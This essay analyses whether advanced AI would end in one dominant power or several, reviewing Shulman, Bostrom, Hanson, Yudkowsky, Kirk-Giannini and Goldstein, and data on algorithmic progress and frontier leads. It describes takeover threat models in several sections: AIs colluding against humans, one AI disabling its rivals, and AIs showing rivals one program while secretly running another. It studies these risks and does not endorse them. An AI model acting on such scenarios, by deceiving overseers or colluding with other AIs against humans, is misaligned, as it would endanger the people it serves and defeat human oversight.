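Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition among emulations would favour groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He called such groups "superorganisms", a term biologists use for colonies of ants and bees. Bostrom relied on this paper for another way that many powers could become one.

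Part of a superorganism's advantage is productivity. An employer could run a rested copy of an emulation for each short task and then delete it. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.

Shulman thought that experiments on education might matter even more, because their benefits accumulate. A superorganism could teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep those that learned best, delete the rest, and repeat the process with the improved copies. The tests and saved copies that he had described in 2008 would keep its members loyal, so it would not need courts to stop them from selling its secrets or making unauthorised copies of themselves.

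Some people might agree to such a life. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Others might see deletion the way a soldier sees dying for a country. A market would need only a few willing people, because employers could copy them without limit.

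Once competition has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let a superorganism outbid other emulations for computers. The others could no longer afford to run. A government might ban superorganisms, but if the economy doubled every few weeks, a country without the ban might soon be much stronger.

Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would face a 90% chance of death if their side struck first, whereas a superorganism would experience the losses as much like the everyday deletion of its members and could replace them as it built new hardware.

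Shulman's mechanism could reduce the number of independent agents, but it gives no reason to expect that only one would remain. Competition would favour superorganisms in general. One might descend from an exceptional lawyer and another from an exceptional engineer, and each might control a different industry or country.

One superorganism could absorb the others only if loyalty removed the main limits on an organisation's size. Bostrom thought it might remove some of them. Large firms and states need supervisors, rules and incentives because their members have interests of their own, and devoted copies would need fewer such controls. But large organisations also suffer because people at the top don't know what people elsewhere know, and because nobody inside has to compete for customers, so even copies who want the same thing can be wrong about how to get it.

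Bostrom noted that copies of one person would also have a narrower range of talents than a rival's staff, though each could train for a different job. He thought a group could avoid this handicap if its builders knew how to give minds of different origins the same final goal. He added that superorganisms would have less of an advantage if employers could legally delete emulations against their will.

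### Unification by treaty

Several powers might also create a singleton by agreement. A treaty could spare them wars, arms races and the race to colonise space that worried Bostrom in his earlier paper. It could also guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living and protect digital minds from exploitation. The obstacles Bostrom considered were checking that everyone complied, punishing anyone who didn't, and agreeing on how to divide the gains.

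Compliance might be hard to check, because digital minds could design weapons without leaving much physical trace. Reliable lie detectors would help, but a leader could order a secret weapons programme, erase her memory of it and pass the test. Bostrom suggested that states might promise in advance to let inspectors test their officials regularly, although a state could cheat before the tests began.

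Shulman proposed joint teams of inspectors. Each ruling superorganism would contribute copies of itself to every team, and the team would run inside a program that all parties could examine. Inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide coded ones. The team would regularly restore its members from saved copies, so they would forget any military secrets they had seen. Each country could then admit inspectors without giving rivals information that would help them attack.

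Checking compliance would not be enough if a party that cheated could become too strong to punish. Bostrom's solution was an independent agency with enough force to overrule every signatory, which would itself be a singleton. He thought superintelligent negotiators would be better than humans at designing an agency that all the parties could trust.

Dividing the gains might be harder than Bostrom allowed. An AI might be able to commit itself publicly and irrevocably to refusing any deal that gave it less than 99% of the benefits. If it did so first, everyone else would have to accept 1% or get nothing. The tactic would fail if its rivals had already committed to refusing unfair offers, and if two AIs made incompatible demands at once, both might lose everything. Bostrom hoped that the parties would settle on a norm of fairness, and he saw no clear reason why, if they were ever going to agree,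 bargaining should delay them for long. But an AI that can make binding promises can also make binding ultimatums, so better bargaining technology doesn't guarantee an agreement.

A treaty would produce a singleton without any dominant project, so Hanson's argument about innovation doesn't count against this route.

### "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK"

In "Total Tech Wars" (2008), Hanson objected to treating new technology as a struggle that only one side could survive. He wrote that every new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. He argued that if a group believes its opponents want total victory, it will refuse to share or compromise, which will make the war real.

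Hanson conceded that a sudden breakthrough in emulation could make one group enormously rich. If the group thought it was at war, it might use that wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage. But he did not think emulation was specially connected with war. Most conflicts in modern society take place within a system of peace and property, and he wanted emulation firms to seek profits and depend on one another as other firms do. He therefore asked people not to talk carelessly about war, because such talk could help create one.

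Yudkowsky replied in "Singletons Rule OK" that a singleton with good values could be much better than unrestrained competition. He used the word "singleton" as broadly as Bostrom did.

Hanson's warning is sensible whoever is right about takeoff, since governments that fear losing everything may take reckless risks. But it is not evidence that several powers would survive, because a prediction can be true even if spreading it is dangerous. Yudkowsky's reply would not reassure a rival government that could not check what values the first AI would have.

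### Bargains that might leave humans out

Yudkowsky also doubts that several superintelligences would help humanity. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he expected twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because they could reason about each other's code, which humans could not do reliably.

Suppose two AIs each control half the world's computers, and a war between them would destroy many of those computers. Each might examine the other's code to learn whether it would keep a promise. They could then build a new AI that served both sets of goals, giving each the share it could have expected from fighting, without the destruction. Humans could not check the agreement or offer comparable proof of their own intentions. The two AIs would in effect have become one power, even if people had created them to restrain each other.

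In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, explain why they don't expect trade to protect humans. Economists have shown that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that trading with a weaker party can be better than ignoring it and still be worse than taking everything it has. A superintelligence might get more by using humans' land and energy itself than by trading for what humans could make with them. Having several superintelligences would not protect humans if they all faced the same choice.

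This argument assumes that none of the superintelligences cares about humans or reliably takes orders from them. If two of Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences did, they could bargain on humanity's behalf. The other eighteen might lose less by leaving humans a small part of the world than by fighting. Whether two would be enough depends on how strong they were and how much the others would gain by removing people.

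AIs might also find it hard to inspect one another. Today's leading systems are large neural networks whose behaviour even their developers can't reliably predict from the code. An AI could show its rivals one program and secretly run another. A superintelligence might eventually overcome these difficulties, but they could let humans keep their bargaining power for a while.

Hanson relies more on law than on AIs' values. He had earlier advised that humans and emulations should live under the same institutions, and in "Prefer Law to Values" (2009) he extended this advice to robots. If AIs settle their own disputes under the same law as humans, robbing humans might weaken the legal protection the AIs depend on.

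But a legal system can protect its members from one another while excluding everybody else, as many human societies have done. AIs that could write and check very detailed agreements would find such exclusion easier. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest while humans and AIs depend on the same courts, contracts and property records, and those institutions are hard to change.

### When several superintelligences could survive

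The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein studied whether one AI would eliminate its rivals in "The Polarity Problem", a draft they posted in 2023. In the simplest model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first powerful AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable a second AI. The second prepares a defence that would permanently protect it. Let *L* be the first AI's lead, *A* the time it needs to attack and *D* the time the second needs to defend itself. The first AI wins if

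A < L + D

The second AI starts late, so it has to prepare its defence quickly enough to make up for the first AI's lead. With a lead of 15 days and a defence that takes 3, several AIs survive only if an attack takes more than 18 days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give examples in which these times are uncertain. If the lead averages 60 days, an attack 6 and a defence 3, the first AI is almost certain to win. If the lead averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, its chance of winning is about 0.3%.

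Partly because of research on computer security, they think attacks may well be quicker than defences. If an attacker and a defender each have time to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker can use the one the defender missed. The balance may change if the defender has the resources to find and repair nearly all the flaws.

The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the inequality because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both AIs take equally long to become capable of attack or defence, so it cancels out. This seems to contradict Bostrom's view that a fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. But they also assume that a completed defence works however much stronger the attacker is. They acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff would matter if a large difference in capability raised the attacker's chance of success.

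An AI able to win might still decide not to attack. In a more elaborate version of the model, it compares the value of winning (*V*), the value of attacking and failing (*F*) and the value of leaving its rival alone (*N*). If it maximises expected value, it attacks when its chance of winning is greater than

(N − F) / (V − F)

For example, suppose winning is worth 100 and leaving the rival alone is worth 60. If a failed attack is still worth 50, because the attacker suffers little punishment, a 20% chance of success is enough to justify attacking. If retaliation or lost trade makes failure worth zero, the attacker needs a 60% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect an attack unless failure would badly hurt the attacker.

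Uncertainty about who is ahead can also discourage attacks, as can a large number of rivals. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may be about to strike. An attacker also has to defeat every rival to end up alone. If it had an independent 90% chance against each of ten rivals, its chance of beating all ten would be about 35%. The chances would not be independent, however, if the rivals used the same software and shared the same flaws.

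The model leaves out bargaining, although even bitter enemies usually do better by settling than by fighting. Suppose that two AIs are competing for resources worth 100 and that each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If the stronger one has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 60 from war and its rival expects 20. Both would therefore prefer a deal that gave the stronger one 70 and its rival 30. But if the stronger one's chance of winning later rises to 90%, it expects 80 from war and has a reason to break the deal.

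Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that rational states may fight when they can't trust each other's promises or have reasons to misrepresent their strength. They think both conditions would hold between power-seeking AIs. Yudkowsky thinks AIs could solve the trust problem by examining each other's code. If he is right, several AIs are more likely to survive than the model implies, but they could also combine against humans more easily.

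### Whether plural power protects humans

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, so humanity has a 10% chance if a single AI wins. In a large population of AIs, about 10% would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as members of a coalition, much as small countries gain influence through alliances. They concede that humans might instead die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

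Their comparison depends on the AIs' values varying independently. With ten independent AIs, the chance that at least one shares human values is 65%. But if all ten developers use similar training methods, they may all succeed or all fail together, and the chance might remain close to 10%. Deliberately making AIs different could help, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that developers might then need a separate method for making each one safe. They also note that more projects would make it harder for humanity to stop building such systems or to shut down a dangerous one.

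Having several AIs might be dangerous even if every one obeyed its owner. The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many people control AIs that can improve themselves, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Peace would then depend on the least cautious owner. The essay calls the outcome frighteningly likely but not inevitable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's results suggest one reason for hope, since an owner who couldn't tell whether others were ahead might prefer to invest in defence.

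Humans would also need reliable agreements with the AIs themselves. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that such agreements would be especially fragile. People and AIs might disagree about who would win a war, because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure and its internal workings hard to interpret. They might also be unable to trust each other's promises. These problems would remain with many AIs, though an AI with friendly values could help humans judge the others.

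Bostrom agreed that social pressure among AIs was no substitute for controlling their goals. With several powers, each owner would still have to make its AI obey, and the owners would also have trouble coordinating with each other. Having several powers protects humans only if some of them serve human interests and can defend those interests.

### What a competitive future would be worth

Bostrom thought the result could be very bad even if Hanson was right and no project ever took over. Once machines can do nearly every job more cheaply than people, human wages fall below what a person needs to live. Bostrom compared people to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s because cars and tractors had replaced them.

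Unlike horses, humans own property and can vote. Owners of capital now receive about 30% of world income, and Bostrom expected their share to approach 100% of a much larger total. People without savings would need help, including many in rich countries such as Denmark and Sweden, where about 30% of the population had more debts than assets. But Bostrom thought even one country could support everyone on Earth with no larger share of its income than many countries already spend on foreign aid. Grace also quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought smart machines would always complement some workers, and the rich would employ many others as coaches, companions and servants.

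Bostrom was more worried about population growth. Digital minds could double in number within minutes if hardware were available. Suppose several clans each double their wealth every year. If one clan also quadruples its membership every year, its wealth per member halves annually and after ten years is about a thousandth of its starting level. A clan whose membership grows by only half each year becomes about eighteen times richer per member over the same period.

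Private property would protect the cautious clan, but if a government shared wealth equally among everyone, the fast-growing clan would gradually make both clans poor. A participant in *Superintelligence 17* observed that many people want to help anyone born without capital and also dislike the prospect of an enormous, poor population. If copying is cheap, helping everyone born without capital could create such a population. Governments could limit copying, but a country with strict limits might fall behind one without them, which is one reason Bostrom took global coordination seriously.

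The digital workers would be poor too. Bostrom thought it would make little difference whether they were slaves or free employees, since both would receive just enough to keep running. If the law gave them higher pay, investors could copy workers who were happy to return the surplus. The workers' happiness would depend on what made them productive. Bostrom imagined that this might be joyful eagerness, which could make their lives wonderful, or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, but he did not claim to know which.

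Hanson judges this future more favourably. He expects most ems to descend from people who enjoy work, and to spend their leisure in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger or disease. Nearly all humans before the Industrial Revolution also lived close to subsistence, and he does not think that made their lives worthless. He expects human values to change a great deal even without AI, so he does not treat unfamiliar values as proof that a future has gone wrong.

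Bostrom's deeper worry was that competition might remove the things that make any life valuable. If engineers learned to separate the parts of an emulated mind, or "em", it could hire one firm to do its arithmetic, another to choose its words and a third to make its decisions. Ems who insisted on doing everything themselves would be less efficient, and over time they might lose out to collections of specialised modules that weren't conscious. The result could be what Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children", a world full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

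Music, humour and play might also disappear. Bostrom suggested that people developed some of these partly to display qualities that others can't easily observe. Future minds might let an auditor inspect their records or code instead. One of Grace's participants asked why men don't already court women by showing an audited statement of their wealth and fitness. Others answered that this would look strange, and that appreciating art shows more than money. Their answers suggest that display could survive for a long time among minds that remained fairly human, even if they had an easier way to signal the same qualities.

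Hanson's view of the brain gives some support to his optimism. If the brain's parts are so tangled that engineers can make only small changes, ems will keep most of the human mind for as long as they can compete. Bostrom also accepted that a mathematics module might work only with a particular language module, but he saw no reason to count on such dependence. Neither argument offers much reassurance about AI that people build from scratch, because its developers would have no human mind to preserve.

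## Whether AI progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones

These competitive futures are more likely if no single project can get far ahead. Suppose that over some years AI developers make training a thousand times more efficient, so that an equally able system needs a thousandth of the computing power. If a single secret insight supplies a factor of 500, the project that has it keeps almost the whole gain from its rivals. If the gain comes from a hundred improvements of about 7% each, a project that keeps ten of them to itself is only twice as efficient as rivals that have the other ninety.

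Even if AI progress comes from many small improvements, one project could still pull far ahead if AI did the research and sped up that project's work more than its competitors'. Evidence about the size of insights can therefore settle only part of the dispute.

### How Hanson measured lumpiness

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in unusually few, large packages. In a 2018 blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he said that unusual lumpiness was the main reason he could see for expecting one AI system to end up far ahead. He proposed testing for it with citations, assuming that researchers cite big advances more often than small ones. A paper in *Science* had reported that dividing each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year gives most disciplines the same distribution. Hanson inferred that AI's distribution would look different if AI research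 were much lumpier than other research. He expected recent machine learning research to fit the usual pattern, but he did not collect the figures.

The test is weak even if Hanson was right about the figures. Citations miss research that companies keep secret, and they measure attention rather than performance. A method that makes training a hundred times cheaper may not get a hundred times as many citations as one that makes it slightly cheaper. Hanson considered a version of this problem in a later note. If citations depended only on how an advance ranked within its field, every field would have the same curve, however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely and suggested that patent values might be a more direct measure.

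A reader commenting on the post gave the example of the first atomic bomb. Physicists made many small improvements, none of which produced an explosion on its own, but together they raised the yield from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. A technology's capabilities may therefore jump even when the insights behind it are small. Hanson had already listed nuclear weapons among the exceptions to his rule.

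Hanson gave other evidence in a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He recalled a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, on which the largest jumps made up a small part of total improvement. He said that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths out its effect. The Go program AlphaGo looked to him like a real lump, or large single advance, but no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. In 2018 he had said that two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence against his view.

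In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson cites a 2013 study by Grace to support his view that better hardware drives better algorithms. If he is right, a project can't get far ahead just by thinking.

### Where the gains in language models came from

Researchers can now test these claims better by training old and new language model designs side by side and measuring how much less computing power the new ones need to reach the same performance.

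Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by the researcher Anson Ho, surveys estimates of how quickly this efficiency improves. Ho thinks it rises about tenfold a year if one counts every stage of training, but his 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. Such estimates show little about who gained. Ho concedes that he assumed in one of his own papers that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false.

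In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier paper's estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and swapped out one component at a time. Most single changes made less than a twofold difference to efficiency. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but making the changes together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9.

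Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes. The Transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It needed about an eighth of the computing power of an older design, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. They extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the last column of the table gives each change's share of the doublings.

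| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they could account for | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a few insights can matter enormously. But researchers at Google and DeepMind published these changes, in 2017 and 2022, so every large laboratory could use them. A small team would have gained much less from having the Transformer to itself, because the Transformer's advantage is modest at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones, and that researchers may not recognise a great improvement until they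 have used a lot of computing power on it.

A rich laboratory could have gained far more from secrecy. If one company had kept the Transformer to itself until 2023, rivals using the older design might have needed hundreds of times as much computing power to match it. Hanson's argument therefore depends both on most innovations being small and on the few large ones spreading.

The results also cast doubt on the kind of evidence Hanson took from locomotives. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger Transformers with one standard refinement. The efficiency of these models rises about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A smooth curve can therefore come from one old insight and steadily larger computers, and the computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Hanson was probably right that hardware drives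 much of the progress in algorithms, but smooth progress doesn't show that many insights produced it.

The main weakness is the size of the extrapolation. Ho says that this kind of study extrapolates "heroically", since the budgets of 2023 were more than ten thousand times those of the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the Transformer's scaling advantage by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the explained gain. They could not explain the remaining factor of 6.5 between their total and the earlier estimate, but suggest that better data may explain some of it.

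Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much better data and better recipes improved pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from new data without adopting a new recipe.

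These years fit Hanson's expectations better, since progress came from repeated rounds of scraping, filtering and adjustment. But Patel and Han's first recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so they could not have found the largest gain in the earlier study. Their biggest training runs also used less than a thousandth of the computing power of a leading model in 2023. They think that careful filtering may matter less for larger models, and that many new recipes were valuable mainly because they made enormous training runs possible. Since they used only public recipes and text, their results don't show whether any company had better ones in private.

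Neither study covers the reinforcement learning that companies now use to train models to reason, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain. That may be another large advance, although competitors soon had reasoning models too.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

The 2023 retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares what the two men expected with what happened. It draws only on the e-book of their debate, to avoid picking out unusually good or bad predictions. It covers claims on which strong evidence had since appeared, mostly ones that Hanson or Yudkowsky had made more than once. It gives each point to the man whose view would have left a believer less surprised by later events.

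| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will emulations or other AI come first? | Emulations, by a small margin | Other AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help other projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
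| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Yes | Not with the right design | Unclear |
| Does human-level AI need few insights or many? | Many | About ten, perhaps fewer | Leans towards Hanson |

The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person. He later said that huge computers were important because researchers' abilities were limited. If he is right, a future AI might still find a far more efficient design, but his view was a poor guide to the last fifteen years.

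The questions about sharing bear most directly on whether one project can pull ahead, and readers disputed one of the author's answers to them. The author had noted that people can average the weights of two related image generators and get a sensible result. A commenter replied that this doesn't work for language models, because there is no good way to transfer knowledge between them. Another observed that developers mostly retrain systems from scratch. The answer about improvements is more secure, because a better Transformer helps with speech and images as well as text, whoever invented it. But it depends on researchers publishing their methods, which they may do less as those methods become more valuable.

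The author's view on whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones relied partly on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. Both models are Transformers. The later study by Gundlach and colleagues makes the evidence more evenly balanced, since one large insight produced the Transformer design and many small ones refined it.

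Hanson estimated in 2012 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries, and he largely repeated this in the 2019 interview. The retrospective doesn't score this estimate. He could still be right, since no system yet does everything people can do. But he does badly by the retrospective's standard, because anyone who believed him would have been astonished by the AI systems of 2026. One commenter said Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on short timelines and very general designs.

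The same commenter thought Hanson was clearly closer to the truth about massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Yudkowsky had expected that a small team with deep new insights could build a self-improving AI, and in 2006 the institute he worked for was raising money to build one. Instead, the leading systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computers and data. This is evidence against a small project coming to dominate AI, but it doesn't rule out dominance by a large company.

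### AI research done by AI

AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research, but most of the figures on this come from the companies that make them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these reports. Anthropic staff surveyed for the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also says its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

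Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and lines of code are a rough measure of progress. Technical workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a 2026 METR survey, but experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI in an experiment METR published in 2025. In the companies' own tests, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they often fail at complex debugging.

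This evidence supports Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would help to improve AI. It does not show whether the benefits are concentrated in one company, because Anthropic and OpenAI both report large increases and other technical workers say they have gained too. Testing whether AI used for research favours its owner would require comparing how much a company's unreleased model speeds up its researchers with how much the best model on sale speeds up its rivals.

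### When a lead would feed on itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled the strongest form of this feedback in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research on AI software, even if nobody added more computers. They called such acceleration a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI explains that the answer depends on the returns to software research, *r*. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2.

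In the simplest version, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research. An explosion then requires *r* to be greater than 1. For illustration, the first doubling of efficiency in the table takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

| Returns to research (r) | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
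| 0.5 | 12 months | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many are too low because they assume that efficiency rises only threefold a year. But he also thinks they include gains that came from using more computing power rather than from researchers' work, which would make them too high. On balance he finds an explosion less likely than he used to, though he doesn't rule it out.

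Cunningham and colleagues extended the condition to the present, when people and experiments still do much of the work. Let *s* be the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. In Eth and Davidson's case *s* is 1. In general, progress keeps accelerating without more people or computers if

r × s > 1

They put *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They estimated *s* using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore increase research effort by about 15%.

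Cunningham and colleagues compared this with what Anthropic's staff had reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. The paper concludes that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

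Their conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of *r*. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the estimate of 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began using so much AI, and the fourfold gain is probably an exaggeration. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

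The threshold also matters for concentration. If two projects have equal staff and computers and share nothing, the leader pulls further ahead above the threshold, as in Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance, while the follower gradually catches up below it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress accelerated, small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. The leader's advantage would grow less if the follower could rent the leader's model.

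At present the advantage looks modest. Suppose a company's private model is three points better than anything its rivals can use. At 9% a point, the company would get about 30% more research effort from the same people and computers. That would be valuable but far from a local explosion.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stop early. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. AI may also improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and much more slowly at the wider range of tasks a project would need to dominate the world. If algorithms work well only at large scale, better software will bring little benefit until a project gets more computers. This limit would stop a small project sooner than a company with huge data centres. Data may be less of an obstacle, since Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t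 prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

Observers may not notice when AI research crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar model, in which feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish what they spend on running AI for research and what share of technical advances their AI systems produce. Figures for each company would also help outsiders see whether one company was gaining more from its AI than the others.

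## Whether rivals could catch up with the leader or stop it

A company that gets more out of its AI than its rivals do will still lose its advantage if they learn its methods quickly enough. How quickly they must do so depends on the pace of progress.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one some months behind the other, and the capability of each doubles at regular intervals. The leader's advantage is then

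capability ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

Capability here has to mean something that can double, such as the amount of research a project's AI can do in a day. The table shows the formula's results for a lead of four months, or about 17 weeks.

| Time in which capability doubles | Doublings during the lead | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|---|
| One year | One-third | 1.26 times |
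| Four months | 1 | 2 times |
| One month | 4 | 16 times |
| One week | 17 | About 130,000 times |

The leader in the first row is about a quarter better than its rival, an advantage many firms have had without gaining the power to rule others. The leader in the last row might be able to do almost anything it liked, even though it is no further ahead in time. This is why Bostrom thought gaps like those in the nuclear and space races would probably be decisive in a fast takeoff.

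But the table keeps the lead fixed while progress speeds up. If the doubling time fell from a year to a month and rivals also caught up twelve times faster, a four-month lead would shrink to ten days, and the leader would still be only 1.26 times as capable as its rivals. A faster takeoff therefore favours the leader only if rivals' ability to catch up speeds up less than progress does.

### How far ahead the leaders are

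OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then was a little over three months, by OpenAI's o1. Epoch counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks.

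Changes in which model holds the record are weaker evidence of close competition than they seem, because Epoch AI counts models, and a company can stay ahead for much longer than any of its models by beating its own record. In Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 comes straight after o1-mini and o3-pro straight after o3, and all four are OpenAI's.

A more informative measure is how long others take to reach a level that the leader has already reached. Open-weight models help measure this because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can have at least that much capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no model was clearly better. The average lag was four months.

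That figure depends on a generous test. Epoch recalculated its scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the rate the best score has risen since September 2024 (14 points a year). Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on this measure the open models have not been narrowing the gap.

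Other tests give similar lags:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long people take. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months, using data up to 1 September 2026.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in the summer of 2026. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The lag was longest in a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.
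- The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open model, on the day its weights come out, with the first closed model to have scored as high. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, gives lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

Raschka's method measures how far behind each open model is at release, when the gap is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when it came out in late 2026. It was still the best open model 29 days later, but was then 93 days behind.

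Applying the formula to Mozilla's data gives a rough estimate that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Open models lag by 4.4 months, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months. The lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. But even an eight-month lag would raise the ratio to only about 2.7. Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and such short trends often change.

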